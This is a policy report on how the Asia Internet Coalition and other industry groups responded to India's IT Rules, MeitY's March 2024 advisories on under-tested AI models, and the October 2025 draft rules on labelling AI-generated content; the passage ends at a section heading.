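# The Asia Internet Coalition and India's rules on AI models and deepfakes, 2024 to 2026

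## The coalition and the Indian law it lobbies on

The Asia Internet Coalition (AIC), founded in 2010, is a trade association that lobbies governments across Asia for large internet and technology companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. In India it writes mainly to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) about online content, usually on when a company should be legally liable for what its users post. MeitY brought AI into that debate with a March 2024 advisory on "under-tested" AI models and October 2025 draft rules on labelling AI-generated content. Both are based on the Information Technology Act of 2000 and a set of rules under it that MeitY has amended several times since 2021.

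### Members and methods

The Asia Internet Coalition (AIC) had 17 members on 23 August 2024, according to an open letter it published that day: Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple, X, LinkedIn, Snap, Pinterest, Spotify, Shopify, Booking.com, Yahoo, FedEx, LINE, Grab, Rakuten and Zalora. The membership may have changed since. AIC's website shows its members only as logos. AIC describes itself as the only trade association that exclusively represents leading global internet companies, although FedEx is a courier firm.

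In that letter to Malaysia's prime minister, AIC asked for a pause in a plan to license social media services, the South China Morning Post reported. Grab, the ride-hailing company, then announced that AIC had "neither informed nor consulted" it. AIC replaced the letter with a version carrying six logos (Meta, LinkedIn, Apple, Amazon, Google and X) and later with one carrying none, according to Scoop's *MCMC ticks off Asia Internet Coalition for ‘fibbing’ on member companies’ endorsement* (2024). The Malaysian regulator demanded proof that AIC had authority to write for the companies it had named. AIC's positions are therefore not necessarily those of every member.

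Jeff Paine, AIC's managing director, signs its submissions. He is based in Singapore and previously worked at Visa, Microsoft and Reuters. In 2014 he also founded PS-engage, a consultancy that helps technology, finance and payments companies deal with governments, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Jeff Paine*. AIC nominates a three-member committee each year to steer its policy.

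Most of AIC's visible work is written. In September and October 2023 it sent four submissions to Indian authorities, on data protection, manipulative website design and two sets of competition regulations. The list kept by the Asia Internet Coalition shows that it also wrote about draft laws in Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia in those two months. A letter of August 2024 to India's telecom regulator is typical in form. In *Asia Internet Coalition (AIC) Industry Counter Comments on Consultation Paper*, Paine (2024) thanked the regulator, offered a meeting, and answered rival submissions point by point in an annex. Reliance Jio and other mobile operators wanted the regulator to bring messaging and calling apps under telecom authorisation. Paine replied that the Information Technology Act already regulated these apps, citing its provisions on interception, blocking, security incidents and content.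 AIC thus cites the Act as sufficient when another regulator wants a role, but disputes how much MeitY may add to it.

### Safe harbour and how a company loses it

In Indian law, an intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of someone else. *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, includes telecom operators, web hosts, search engines, payment sites and online marketplaces in this category. Its limits are disputed. In September 2026 the government challenged Meta's status as an intermediary over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). Chatbots are harder to classify because they compose text as well as passing it on. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that an AI service's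 status depends on its nature and functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

Intermediary status matters because section 79 of the Act shields an intermediary from liability for its users' content. To keep this protection, known as safe harbour, a company must not select or modify the information it transmits. It must also observe "due diligence", which the government spells out in rules, and remove unlawful content once it has "actual knowledge" of it. The Supreme Court read that last phrase narrowly in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). Under the ruling, as Human Rights Watch (2026) summarised it, a company must comply with a takedown notice only when its knowledge comes from a court order or a government notification.

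A company that breaks the conditions loses safe harbour, though the breach alone is not an offence. A prosecutor or claimant can then pursue the company over a user's content under whatever law that content broke. Scroll.in gives the Information Technology Act and the penal code as examples. This is a large legal risk for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, and it explains why AIC treats every new due diligence duty as a threat to safe harbour.

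MeitY set out those duties in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules of February 2021, known as the IT Rules. A company must publish its terms of use, tell users what they may not post, appoint a grievance officer who answers complaints within fixed periods, and obey takedown orders. Significant social media intermediaries, which are social media services with more registered Indian users than a government-set threshold, have further duties, such as offering users a way to verify their accounts. Under Rule 7, a company that breaks the rules loses safe harbour.

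To make or amend a rule, the government must stay within the powers that section 87 of the Act delegates to it, "notify" the rule (publish it officially) and lay it before Parliament. MeitY has often published a draft first, so that groups like AIC can comment. An advisory, in which the ministry writes to companies to tell them what it expects, needs none of this. In December 2026, for example, the ministry called on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected (Hindustan Times, *Tell users about takedown notices*, 2026). SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, argues that advisories are not binding and are not "law" under the constitutional provision that permits limits on speech.

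In practice, an advisory usually sets out how the ministry interprets duties that do bind companies, so a company that ignores one risks losing its safe harbour if a court agrees with the ministry. In 2026, two years after the advisory on AI models, MeitY also proposed draft rule 3(4), which would make compliance with its advisories, clarifications and guidelines a condition of safe harbour. CCG, a research centre in Delhi, objected that this exceeds section 87 and lets the ministry avoid Parliament. In August an official said that MeitY might notify the rule separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

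### What AIC told the ministry, and what the ministry did

In 2019 AIC wrote to Ajay Prakash Sawhney, then the ministry's secretary, about draft intermediary rules against fake news and child sexual abuse material. A committee of officials studying lynchings and the spread of fake news had recommended criminal proceedings against the Indian heads of social media companies whose platforms carried such material. According to Inc42's *Regulating Social Media Content Will Jeopardise Free Speech*, AIC objected that the draft failed to address safe harbour, privacy and users' free speech, and that its burdensome duties would probably make companies lose safe harbour. AIC referred the ministry to the Manila Principles, an international guide to intermediary liability under which platforms restrict content only on a judicial order. Paine asked policymakers to "avoid reactive regulation".

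About two years later, the ministry went further with the IT Rules of 2021, which also covered digital news and video streaming. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the Act did not include either. The rules also required messages to be traceable, which would compromise end-to-end encryption. Any effect of the 2019 letter is hard to find in these rules. According to its own list, AIC issued a public statement on them in May 2021.

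MeitY published draft amendments in June 2022. According to Menon's *Big Tech Companies Want India To Make Changes*, it thought the 2021 rules had made platforms more accountable but had left gaps concerning "Big Tech". The draft required a company to "ensure compliance" with its own terms of use and to "cause the user" not to post prohibited content. Previously, the company only had to inform users of the terms.

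The Asia Internet Coalition (2022) replied on 6 July that these changes were *ultra vires* section 79, meaning that they went beyond what the parent law allows. It argued that a company cannot control what a user does, so it could "cause" compliance only by monitoring posts and censoring them in advance. Monitoring would contradict the "actual knowledge" condition as the Supreme Court read it, because the company would have to look for unlawful content before any court or official had identified it. Censoring in advance could also breach the condition that an intermediary must not select or modify what it transmits. A company that obeyed the rule could therefore lose its protection under section 79. AIC proposed that the government put the prohibition on users instead.

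The point about actual knowledge seems stronger than the point about selecting and modifying. The latter fits poorly with another part of the same submission, where AIC praised its members for enforcing community guidelines, suspending accounts and hearing appeals. Large platforms already make editorial decisions of a sort every day and still claim safe harbour. They object to making those decisions on the government's terms, with liability for each mistake.

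AIC's objection to the deadline was more practical. The draft cut the time companies had to resolve complaints seeking the removal of prohibited content from 15 days to 72 hours. AIC accepted that non-consensual sexual images justify a very short deadline because the harm is urgent. But the draft applied the 72-hour limit to all ten categories of prohibited content, from defamation to obscenity, however serious the complaint. AIC argued that staff handling too many complaints at once might miss the serious ones. Its submission contains no data on complaint volumes, so a reader cannot judge how likely that is.

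The draft also created a Grievance Appellate Committee, a government body that would hear users' appeals against the decisions of a company's grievance officer. AIC attacked it from several sides:

- The draft did not say who would sit on the committee, whether companies could speak in their own defence, or whether the committee could demand commercially sensitive information.
- Defamation and similar questions belong to the courts, and a committee of executive officers would breach the separation of powers. AIC wanted judicial officers to hold at least a majority.
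- The power to make rules covers due diligence by intermediaries. It does not extend to creating a quasi-judicial body.

AIC asked for at least six months for the industry to set up its own appeals mechanism. Companies would then have run the body that handled complaints about them. Outside the industry, the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian civil liberties group, objected that the committee would make the government the arbiter of permissible speech, and two American business councils also questioned the committee, according to Inc42's *IT Rules Amendments*.

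The ministry notified the amendments in October 2022. It kept the committee, the 72-hour limit for most removal requests, and the duty to respect users' constitutional rights, which AIC had called ambiguous because those rights bind the state and not private companies. But one change met AIC's complaint. PRS Legislative Research's *Amendments to IT Rules, 2021* records that a company now had to make "reasonable efforts" to cause users not to post prohibited content. This makes a considerable legal difference, because a company can show that it tried even if a user broke the rules.

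The next dispute began in January 2023, while MeitY was consulting on rules for online gaming. On what would have been the last day for comments, it added an unrelated clause on misinformation, according to Access Now (2023). The clause would require platforms to make efforts to stop users circulating anything identified as "fake or false" by the fact-check unit of the Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity arm, or by another authorised agency. AIC responded formally in March 2023 with its *AIC Industry Submission on MEITY’s Proposed Amendments to the IT Rules*.

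MeitY notified the clause on 6 April. The final text no longer named the Press Information Bureau, but it still gave the job to a unit the government would set up, and it covered content about "any business of the Central Government". Bhatnagar (2023) called the consultation flawed in *India’s Regulatory Response to Online Misinformation Arguably Violates International Human Rights Law*. On 17 April, in remarks that The Wire reprinted, Paine said the rules gave the government broad takedown power without adequate safeguards and could "profoundly infringe on press freedom". Newspaper editors and publishers had also protested, and the comedian Kunal Kamra had gone to court. The Supreme Court stayed the fact-check unit in March 2024, and the Bombay High Court struck the provision down that September.

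### The arguments that recur

AIC's most developed argument is that the ministry exceeds its legal powers. In 2019 AIC complained only that the draft fell short of Indian precedent, but by 2022 it was making a clause-by-clause case under section 79. This argument should be easier to make against an advisory, because the ministry issues advisories without using its rule-making power.

AIC objects to vague wording almost as often. In 2022 it objected to the terms "decency", "morality" and "ensure compliance", and in 2023 to a fact-checking power that lacked a clear definition. On AIC's reading, a company in India can lose its safe harbour over a single instance of non-compliance, so a company that is unsure what a rule requires will tend to remove too much content.

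AIC generally asks for deadlines to be extended or for the old limit to stay. It did this with the 72-hour deadline, and again in October 2023, when it sought more time to implement the data protection law. Its argument about the cost of doing business is the least supported. In 2022 AIC warned that the amendments would "negate" the government's commitment to ease of doing business and would hurt smaller companies in particular, but it did not estimate the cost of compliance. It usually also proposes a softer alternative, as it did with self-regulation in 2022 and "voluntary mechanisms" in 2023.

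## The March 2024 advisory on under-tested AI models and its replacement

On 1 March 2024, MeitY told online platforms to get the government's permission before offering Indian users AI models that were still in testing or unreliable. It dropped this requirement two weeks later in a replacement advisory that kept most of the other demands. An answer that Google's chatbot gave about the prime minister prompted the first advisory, but MeitY had been writing to platforms about AI-generated content since November 2023.

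### From deepfakes to Gemini

The earlier letters concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) reports that in November 2023 MeitY told significant social media intermediaries to take down a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected, and made their safe harbour depend on doing so. In December it told all intermediaries to follow the IT Rules, in particular Rule 3(1)(b), which lists the content that users may not post. A law firm's note, JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), dates the December letter to the 23rd, but the parliamentary record of the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house, dates it to the 26th. The later date is very probably right, because MeitY also used it when it cited the letter by number in March.

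In January 2024 the ministry indicated that it might amend Rule 3(1)(b) to cover AI models as well as deepfakes if the Digital India Act, a planned new law for the sector, took too long, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024).

Shortly before the March advisory, a journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. *India Advises Pre-Approval for New AI Deployments by Tech Firms* quotes Gemini as answering that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterized as fascist". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for IT, called the answer a direct violation of the intermediary rules and of criminal law. Google adjusted the model and said it was experimental and not entirely reliable. It also apologised to the government, according to CoinGeek's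 *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public*. Within days MeitY had made "unreliable" a regulatory category, although it is not clear that the ministry took the word from Google.

Officials gave a broader reason for the advisory than one AI answer. According to Mondaq's *AI In The Spotlight* (2024), S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the main reason was that AI tools gave different results in different territories, which could become a serious concern before the coming general election. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India’s New AI Advisory* (2024) linked the advisory to both Gemini and the election, and described growing government scrutiny of foreign technology companies. These explanations are compatible, since an AI answer about the prime minister matters more to a government just before a vote.

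### The demands of 1 March

MeitY addressed the advisory to "all intermediaries / platforms". Under MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), a company had to do the following:

- Get the government's explicit permission before making an "under-testing / unreliable" AI model, software or algorithm available to users in India.
- Label the output of any such model as possibly fallible or unreliable. The company "may" also use a consent pop-up to warn users, so the pop-up was optional.
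- Ensure that its AI did not let users post or share content that Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits, or break the Information Technology Act in any other way.
- Ensure that its systems, with or without AI, did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten "the integrity of the electoral process".
- Tell users, in its terms of service among other places, that dealing in unlawful content could cost them their accounts and lead to punishment.
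- Label synthetic text, audio or video made with its tools, or embed permanent metadata in it, if people could use the content as misinformation or a deepfake. The label or metadata had to help trace the content to the company's software, the user or the "first originator".
- Comply immediately, and report to the ministry within 15 days on the action it had taken.

The letter ended with a warning that companies and users who broke the Act or the IT Rules could face prosecution.

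Only some of the advisory restated existing duties. As AZB & Partners noted, the IT Rules already required companies to tell users about the consequences of posting unlawful content. But neither the Act nor Rule 3(1)(b) specifically makes it unlawful to carry biased content that might affect an election. The permission requirement was also new, and it drew most of the criticism.

### The exemption for startups

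On 4 March Chandrasekhar posted two clarifications on X. In the first he wrote that the need for permission was only for "large platforms and will not apply to startups". In the second, which Sinha described as sounding annoyed, he argued that platforms already risked criminal liability and the loss of safe harbour if their AI enabled unlawful content, so a company releasing a "lab level" system to the public could protect itself by asking the government first. He blamed the "noise and confusion" on people who should have known better.

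Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for IT, said the same day that the advisory was not binding and was meant for significant social media intermediaries. That was hard to reconcile with the text, in which MeitY demanded "explicit permission" and immediate compliance from everyone. The category was also an odd fit for the problem, because a chatbot like Gemini is not a social network.

MeitY seems to have got round this by reaching AI models through the platform companies connected to them. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) names eight recipients: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft/LinkedIn and ShareChat. Google was included "for Gemini". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was not on the list, but Microsoft, a large investor in it, was included "for OpenAI".

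### The objections, and what the ministry answered

AIC's August 2024 membership list includes every recipient of the advisory except ShareChat, an Indian company, if LinkedIn's membership counts for its parent, Microsoft. AIC therefore had an obvious reason to object, but no submission from it on the advisory, or press report of one, appears to be public. A partial explanation is that AIC often responds to published drafts, as it did in *AIC Comments on Consultation Paper*, and MeitY had not published a draft of the advisory. However, AIC also commented on the IT Rules of 2021 and the fact-check clause of 2023 after the ministry had notified them. It may have raised the matter privately.

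The loudest public critics were startup founders. Several said the advisory "kills startups trying to build something in the field", because only giant corporations could afford the extra testing and approval process. Martin Casado, an American venture capitalist, also criticised it. Hasgeek, which runs communities for Indian software developers, collected the views of developers, founders, lawyers and policy analysts in *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY's Advisory*, a report meant for the ministry. The report warned that the permission requirement would obstruct small companies and might create a Big Tech monopoly. AIC could hardly have made this argument, because its members are the companies that the founders expected to benefit.

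The ministry responded to the founders with Chandrasekhar's exemption. It was a substantial concession, but he made it in a social media post, and Hasgeek asked whether such posts had any legal force. He also did not define "startup". AZB & Partners pointed out that some startups have very large user bases and might also count as large platforms. The exemption also offered little to startups whose products run on a large company's model, since that company would still need permission to offer the model in India.

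Critics also complained that they could not tell what MeitY wanted them to do. Neither the Act nor the IT Rules defines a "platform", an "under-testing" model or an "unreliable" one, and Sinha added that the last two terms have no accepted scientific meaning. The wording was also ambiguous in ordinary English. "Under-testing" suggests a model still in trials, and JSA paraphrased it as "under-trial". The press and MeitY's later text instead used "under-tested", which suggests a model that has not been tested enough and, unlike "under-testing", could describe a finished product.

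Hasgeek listed the practical gaps:

- MeitY had not said which office would grant permission or how to apply for it.
- It had set no standard for testing a model for bias, or for measuring how fallible its output was.
- Companies that had not received the letter did not know whether they owed the ministry a report.

Hasgeek asked for a later deadline, official clarification and continuing public consultation. It also wanted MeitY to reconsider the compliance clause until enforceable rules existed. The ministers' replies narrowed the group of companies concerned but left the terms undefined. *Navigating MEITY's Advisory On Deployment Of AI Models* (Muskan Modi, 2024) reports some talk of an application process in which developers would demonstrate or stress-test their products. This might have addressed part of the complaint, but MeitY withdrew the requirement before setting one up.

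The legal objection was more fundamental. Sinha argued that an advisory can explain existing law, but that MeitY had cited no provision that let it demand approval in advance. Chandrasekhar's insurance argument added to the problem. If permission protected a company from liability, some law had to give the government power to grant that protection, and he did not identify one. Sinha also asked why startups should go without the insurance if it was worth having. Muskan Modi, writing for the law firm Naik Naik & Company, found that Rule 13 lets MeitY issue advisories. But the rule concerns publishers, a separate category from intermediaries, and she doubted that it extended to AI governance.

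Vaishnaw answered that the advisory was not binding. This largely settles the question of the ministry's power, but it also means that no company had to ask for permission. The recipients still had reason to worry about their safe harbour, because MeitY had framed the letter as a statement of their due diligence duties. The text was also hard to find at first. Lawyers writing for DataGuidance noted that it was not yet on the ministry's website.

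### The replacement of 15 March

MeitY replaced the first advisory with a new one on 15 March. It again addressed the advisory to all intermediaries and platforms but sent it to the same eight recipients. The table compares the two versions.

| Demand | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Required | Dropped |
| Label on the output of such models | Required | Kept; also covers "further development on such models" |
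| Consent pop-up | Optional | Kept |
| No unlawful content through AI | Under Rule 3(1)(b) and the Act | Kept; widened to other laws in force |
| No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Required | Unchanged |
| Telling users the consequences of unlawful content | Required | Unchanged |
| Label or metadata on possible deepfakes and misinformation | Required | Kept; tracing clause reworded |
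| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Compliance | Immediate | Immediate |

Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* lists the same two obligations as dropped. Press reports, including Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*, which relied on a copy seen by the news site Moneycontrol, described the remaining obligations as unchanged but more softly worded. That slightly understates the reach of the new version, because its clause on unlawful content now covered "other laws in force". AZB & Partners called the result expansive.

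The replacement advisory changed the tracing clause, which could matter to messaging companies. On 1 March, MeitY had wanted labels or metadata that could identify the "first originator" of a deepfake. This was similar to the message tracing in the 2021 rules, which threatened end-to-end encryption. According to Muskan Modi's summary, the metadata should now show which user or computer altered the content. Neither her summary nor AZB & Partners' mentions the first originator.

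The replacement advisory kept the labelling requirement, arguably the hardest demand to meet. It applied to any tool whose output someone might "potentially" use as misinformation, which covers almost every image, voice or text generator. Watermarks are easy to remove, and a platform that only hosts a file may be unable to tell how it was made. AZB & Partners noted that MeitY gave no guidance on which labels or watermarks it would accept.

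The ministry also did not write the startup exemption into the new text. This mattered less once companies no longer needed permission, but the advisory, read literally, still required small companies to label their models and mark their synthetic content. Only the ministers' statements suggested that they were exempt.

Under the replacement advisory, as Lokmat Times quoted it, under-tested or unreliable models "should be made available to users in India only after appropriately labelling" their possible unreliability. The clause has no permission requirement. Business Today, which listed the eight large platforms that received the letter, also reported that MeitY had revoked the approval requirement. Two legal commentaries published by Mondaq, one in March and Muskan Modi's in April, say that the requirement survived for those eight platforms. Their wording is very similar, so the second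 is weak confirmation of the first. Most likely, someone mistook the list of companies that received the letter for a list of companies that still needed permission.

In September 2024, MeitY sent platforms another letter, which it described as a continuation of its December and 15 March advisories, according to Mondaq's *New MeitY Advisory Seeks Prompt Removal Of Prohibited Content From Platforms*. The 15 March advisory was still in force in November, as Mohanty and Sahu (2024) noted in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*.

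### Why MeitY dropped the permission requirement

MeitY does not seem to have publicly explained the change. In the new advisory it complained, much as before, that companies were often negligent about due diligence, according to LatestLY's *Govt Removes Permit Requirement for Untested AI Models, Calls for Labelling Content*.

Outside observers mostly attributed the withdrawal to criticism. Mohanty and Sahu wrote that it followed "sharp criticism", and AZB & Partners wrote that it was "presumably" due to industry concerns. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* instead cited ambiguities in the first text. Nachiappan (2024), in *India’s Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as evidence of an agile government. That may be too generous, since the ministry had demanded immediate compliance with terms it had not defined.

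The timing is consistent with criticism having contributed to the replacement. Founders and lawyers objected within days, both ministers were issuing clarifications by 4 March, and MeitY replaced the advisory just as the 15-day deadline for status reports expired. MeitY therefore didn't have to judge reports on a permission system for which it had published no procedure.

But criticism from startups cannot easily explain the whole reversal. Chandrasekhar had already exempted them on 4 March, and he could have made the exemption official while keeping the requirement for large platforms. Instead, MeitY dropped the requirement for everyone. The weak legal basis, the missing procedure and private pressure from the eight recipients are all plausible reasons, though there is no public evidence of private pressure.

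Support for the requirement inside MeitY may also have been weaker than the letter implied. An unnamed official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory resulted from another agency's influence and wasn't MeitY's own idea. If so, the ministry may have welcomed a reason to back down. But this is one anonymous account, and officials have an obvious motive to disown an unpopular measure.

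No official in these accounts named AIC or any other trade body as a reason for the change. Startups were the only group to which a minister publicly conceded anything, and AIC does not represent them.

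## The October 2025 draft on labelling AI content and the industry's objections

On 22 October 2025, MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules that would require companies to label AI-generated content. MeitY had already asked for labels or metadata on possible deepfakes in its March 2024 advisory, but only by letter. The draft would make labelling a due diligence duty, so a company that neglected it could lose safe harbour. Some labels would have to cover at least a tenth of a picture or the first tenth of an audio clip.

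### Where the draft came from

Petitioners including the journalist Rajat Sharma had asked the Delhi High Court to make the government regulate deepfakes. In November 2024, MeitY told the court that it had set up a committee to study the problem. According to Reuters' *India cites growing risks, proposes strict rules to label AI content* (2025), the actors Abhishek Bachchan and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan also sued, asking a judge in New Delhi to remove AI videos that infringed their intellectual property and to prohibit new ones. Reuters also linked the draft to similar moves by the European Union and China.

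MeitY cited public discussion, debates in Parliament and recent viral deepfakes. In its explanatory note, quoted in Daily Excelsior's *Govt Proposes Tweaks In IT Rules; Moots Labelling, Markers For AI-Generated Content*, the ministry warned that people could use such content to damage reputations, influence elections or commit fraud. It wanted users to be able to tell synthetic content from authentic content.

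MeitY first allowed 15 days for comments, until 6 November. It extended the deadline to 13 November after several companies asked for more time, as Sharma reported in *Draft deepfake rules not practical* (2025).

### What the draft would require

MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) would add rule 2(1)(wa), which defines synthetically generated information (SGI) as information "artificially or algorithmically" created, generated, modified or altered with a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition is not limited to pictures and sound, and it does not require deception, harm or the use of AI. A photograph brightened in ordinary editing software could therefore qualify.

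Rule 2(1A) would make references to "information" used to commit an unlawful act include SGI throughout the IT Rules. The existing duties on prohibited content and takedown orders, and large platforms' duties to trace messages and monitor for certain unlawful material, would then explicitly apply to deepfakes.

MeitY also proposed that a company removing prohibited content, through its own "reasonable efforts" or after a complaint, would not breach certain conditions of safe harbour, including the one against selecting or modifying what it transmits. This would have answered part of AIC's 2022 argument that censoring posts in advance could breach that condition. But MeitY mentioned only removing content or disabling access to it, so it is unclear under the draft whether labelling a user's video counts as modifying it.

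Rule 3(3), which contains the 10% label, would apply to intermediaries that offer tools for making or altering SGI. They would have to label the output or embed "permanent unique metadata or identifier" in it, and could not let users remove either. As MeitY worded the rule, the metadata would also have to be visible or audible and meet the 10% minimum. Metadata normally sits unseen inside a file, so a company could hardly comply with metadata alone. The rule has no separate measure for text.

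Rule 4(1A) covers significant social media intermediaries, which at the time meant services with at least 5 million registered users in India. Before publishing anything, such a platform would have to ask the user whether it was synthetically generated, use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to check the answer, and label the content if either the user or the check confirmed that it was. This label has no minimum size, so reports that platforms must put a 10% label on all AI content overstate the requirement. Instagram would have to put a label covering at least 10% of the display on a video made with Meta's own AI tool, but only "an appropriate label or notice" on one made elsewhere.

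A platform that knowingly permitted or promoted SGI in breach of the rules, or failed to act on it, would count as failing in its due diligence. It is unclear how much effort would be enough. In an explanation to the rule, MeitY asked for "reasonable and proportionate" checks but also told platforms to "ensure" that no SGI appeared without a declaration or label, even though a platform could make every reasonable check and still miss a fake. The ministry had resolved a similar problem in 2022 by requiring only "reasonable efforts".

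### The trade bodies that replied

AIC may have commented on the draft, but no submission from it appears to be public. The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), another trade body that represented some of AIC's largest members, did reply. Sharma lists Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Snapchat among IAMAI's members. All of them were on AIC's August 2024 membership list, Snapchat through its parent company Snap. Netflix was not on that list, but Northeast Herald's *US tech majors fight Indian telecom networks’ bid to regulate internet services* names it as an AIC member, so it may belong to both groups.

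This overlap does not make IAMAI's filing a statement of AIC's position, because IAMAI also represents Indian consumer companies such as Zomato and Ola, and the telecom operators Jio and Airtel. Jio and AIC disagreed in 2024 about whether messaging apps should need telecom authorisation. Even within one trade body, membership is weak evidence that a company agreed to a particular text, as Grab's complaint about the Malaysian letter showed.

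IAMAI sent its 11-page filing on the last evening of the consultation, calling the draft "unimplementable" and predicting "large-scale disruptions" to the digital economy. Aryan reports in *AI content norms unimplementable* that IAMAI wanted the ministry to stay "technology-neutral" and apply the same rules for removing unlawful content however it was made. That approach would mean dropping most of the draft.

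Nasscom, the main association of India's IT industry, wanted rules on harmful or misleading synthetic media, not on everything an algorithm had altered. So did BSA, an alliance of global software companies, according to Werner's (2025) *India’s Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules on AI-Generated Content*, which relies on reporting by The Economic Times. In its letter of 4 November, BSA (2025) welcomed the ministry's initiative. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), which Nasscom founded, also supported labelling in principle but wanted MeitY to phase it in and adjust it to the risk.

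The Asia Video Industry Association (AVIA) wrote mainly on behalf of companies that make and distribute video. In *Proposed Amendments to the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics* (2025), AVIA said it had had little time to consult its members and asked for another round of consultation. It also wanted an exemption for content from broadcasters and publishers, who already have their own complaints system. AVIA feared that platforms would protect their safe harbour by removing legitimate dramatisations and news graphics, and asked MeitY to limit takedowns to cases of "actual knowledge".

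### A definition that covers ordinary editing

Industry and civil society agreed most about the definition. IAMAI called it "vague and highly subjective". Aryan quotes its examples, a colour-corrected photograph and an audio track with the background noise removed. Both look or sound authentic and mislead nobody. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns* adds text corrected with autocorrect. At a roundtable held by The Dialogue, a Delhi think tank, content creators said that almost everything in their industry was now "AI-enhanced", which they distinguished from "AI-authored". They worried that they would lose their audiences' trust if all of it were labelled, according to Lokmat Times' *Stakeholders flag concerns over blanket labelling in draft IT rules*.

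SFLC.in likewise warned of over-censorship, because the definition could include anything a computer had helped to generate or modify. WITNESS (2025), an international human rights organisation that works with video, said in comments filed on 6 November that the draft could lead to overly broad takedowns of satire, art and journalism.

The objection seems right. MeitY justified the draft by citing deepfakes that show people doing or saying things they never did, but the draft's definition would also cover a holiday photo with a filter. The phrase "reasonably appears to be authentic" does little to narrow the definition, since most ordinary photographs appear authentic. It might exclude an obvious cartoon or parody, though Nishith Desai Associates thought it would remain unclear whether satire and re-enactments were covered.

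The proposed fixes also have problems. AVIA suggested limiting SGI to content that "deceptively" appears authentic and that is intended or likely to cause "user harm and violation of law". Under that wording, platforms would only have to label content that was probably unlawful, which they should usually be removing anyway. AVIA also wanted to delete "modified" and "altered" from the definition. This would exempt routine editing, but it might also exempt a deepfake made by putting a politician's face or voice into a genuine video.

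DSCI proposed grading content by risk. High-risk categories would include realistic impersonation, election manipulation, simulated financial fraud and sexual images made without consent, and would require visible labels, embedded provenance data and auditable detection. Satire that people might mistake for fact, and synthetic product endorsements, would need only contextual labels and notices. This proposal fits the ministry's stated purpose better than the draft does. However, it requires platforms to judge what a video means and how viewers will take it, which is harder than judging whether software made it. A list of exempt edits, such as colour correction and noise removal, would be easier to apply.

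### A tenth of the picture

A frame of high-definition video is 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, or 2,073,600 pixels in all. A label covering 10% of it would occupy 207,360 pixels. As a band across the full width, it would be 108 pixels high:

207,360 ÷ 1920 = 108

A square label in the corner would measure about 455 pixels on each side, more than two-fifths of the height of the frame. On a 60-second audio clip, the label would take up the first 6 seconds. Nishith Desai Associates gives the example of a 10-minute clip, which would begin with a one-minute notice.

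MeitY gave no reason for choosing 10%, and Nishith Desai Associates called the figure arbitrary. Dhruv Garg of the Indian Governance and Policy Project (IGAP), a think tank, told Reuters that the 10% requirement was among the first attempts anywhere to set a measurable visibility standard. IGAP later called it technically unrealistic and potentially intrusive, according to Storyboard18's *IGAP flags overreach in MeitY’s draft deepfake regulations, warns of pre-emptive censorship*.

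After the March 2024 advisory, lawyers complained that MeitY had not said which labels it would accept. With a 10% minimum, companies would at least know how large to make the label, and they could not hide a tiny notice in a corner. But area is a crude measure of whether people notice a label. A faint watermark covering a tenth of the screen could be harder to read than a small white caption on a black background.

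AVIA objected that one label size does not suit every format, since viewers move between phones and televisions. This objection is weaker against a percentage than against a fixed number of pixels, because a percentage scales with the picture. AVIA also claimed, without evidence, that labels might drive viewers to pirate sites. The harm to creative work is clearer. A film scene with a few computer-generated details could count as SGI, and a label covering a tenth of the picture would spoil the scene without protecting anyone.

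BSA also pointed out that labels are easy to remove. Anyone could crop the 108-pixel band and keep 90% of the frame, or cut the first six seconds of the audio. The draft would stop the toolmaker from helping users remove a label, but they could do it in another program. BSA preferred machine-readable markers that follow international standards such as C2PA, a specification for recording a file's origin and edits. According to Werner, it also thought visible labels would make Indian content less competitive abroad.

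Hidden markers can fail as well. According to Storyboard18, IGAP warned that uploading a file often strips its metadata, and that people can get round watermarking tools such as Google's SynthID by editing the content. Viewers also can't see a hidden marker unless the platform reads it and displays a notice. Nishith Desai Associates proposed visible or audible labels for high-risk content and machine-readable ones for the rest, which seems more sensible than a uniform 10% rule. The proposal would still need an agreed technical standard, which the draft did not name.

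Nasscom questioned whether labelling was technically feasible and noted that uniform requirements could disproportionately burden startups and small businesses. Neither Werner's account nor DSCI's similar point about small platforms includes a cost estimate.

### Declarations that platforms cannot verify

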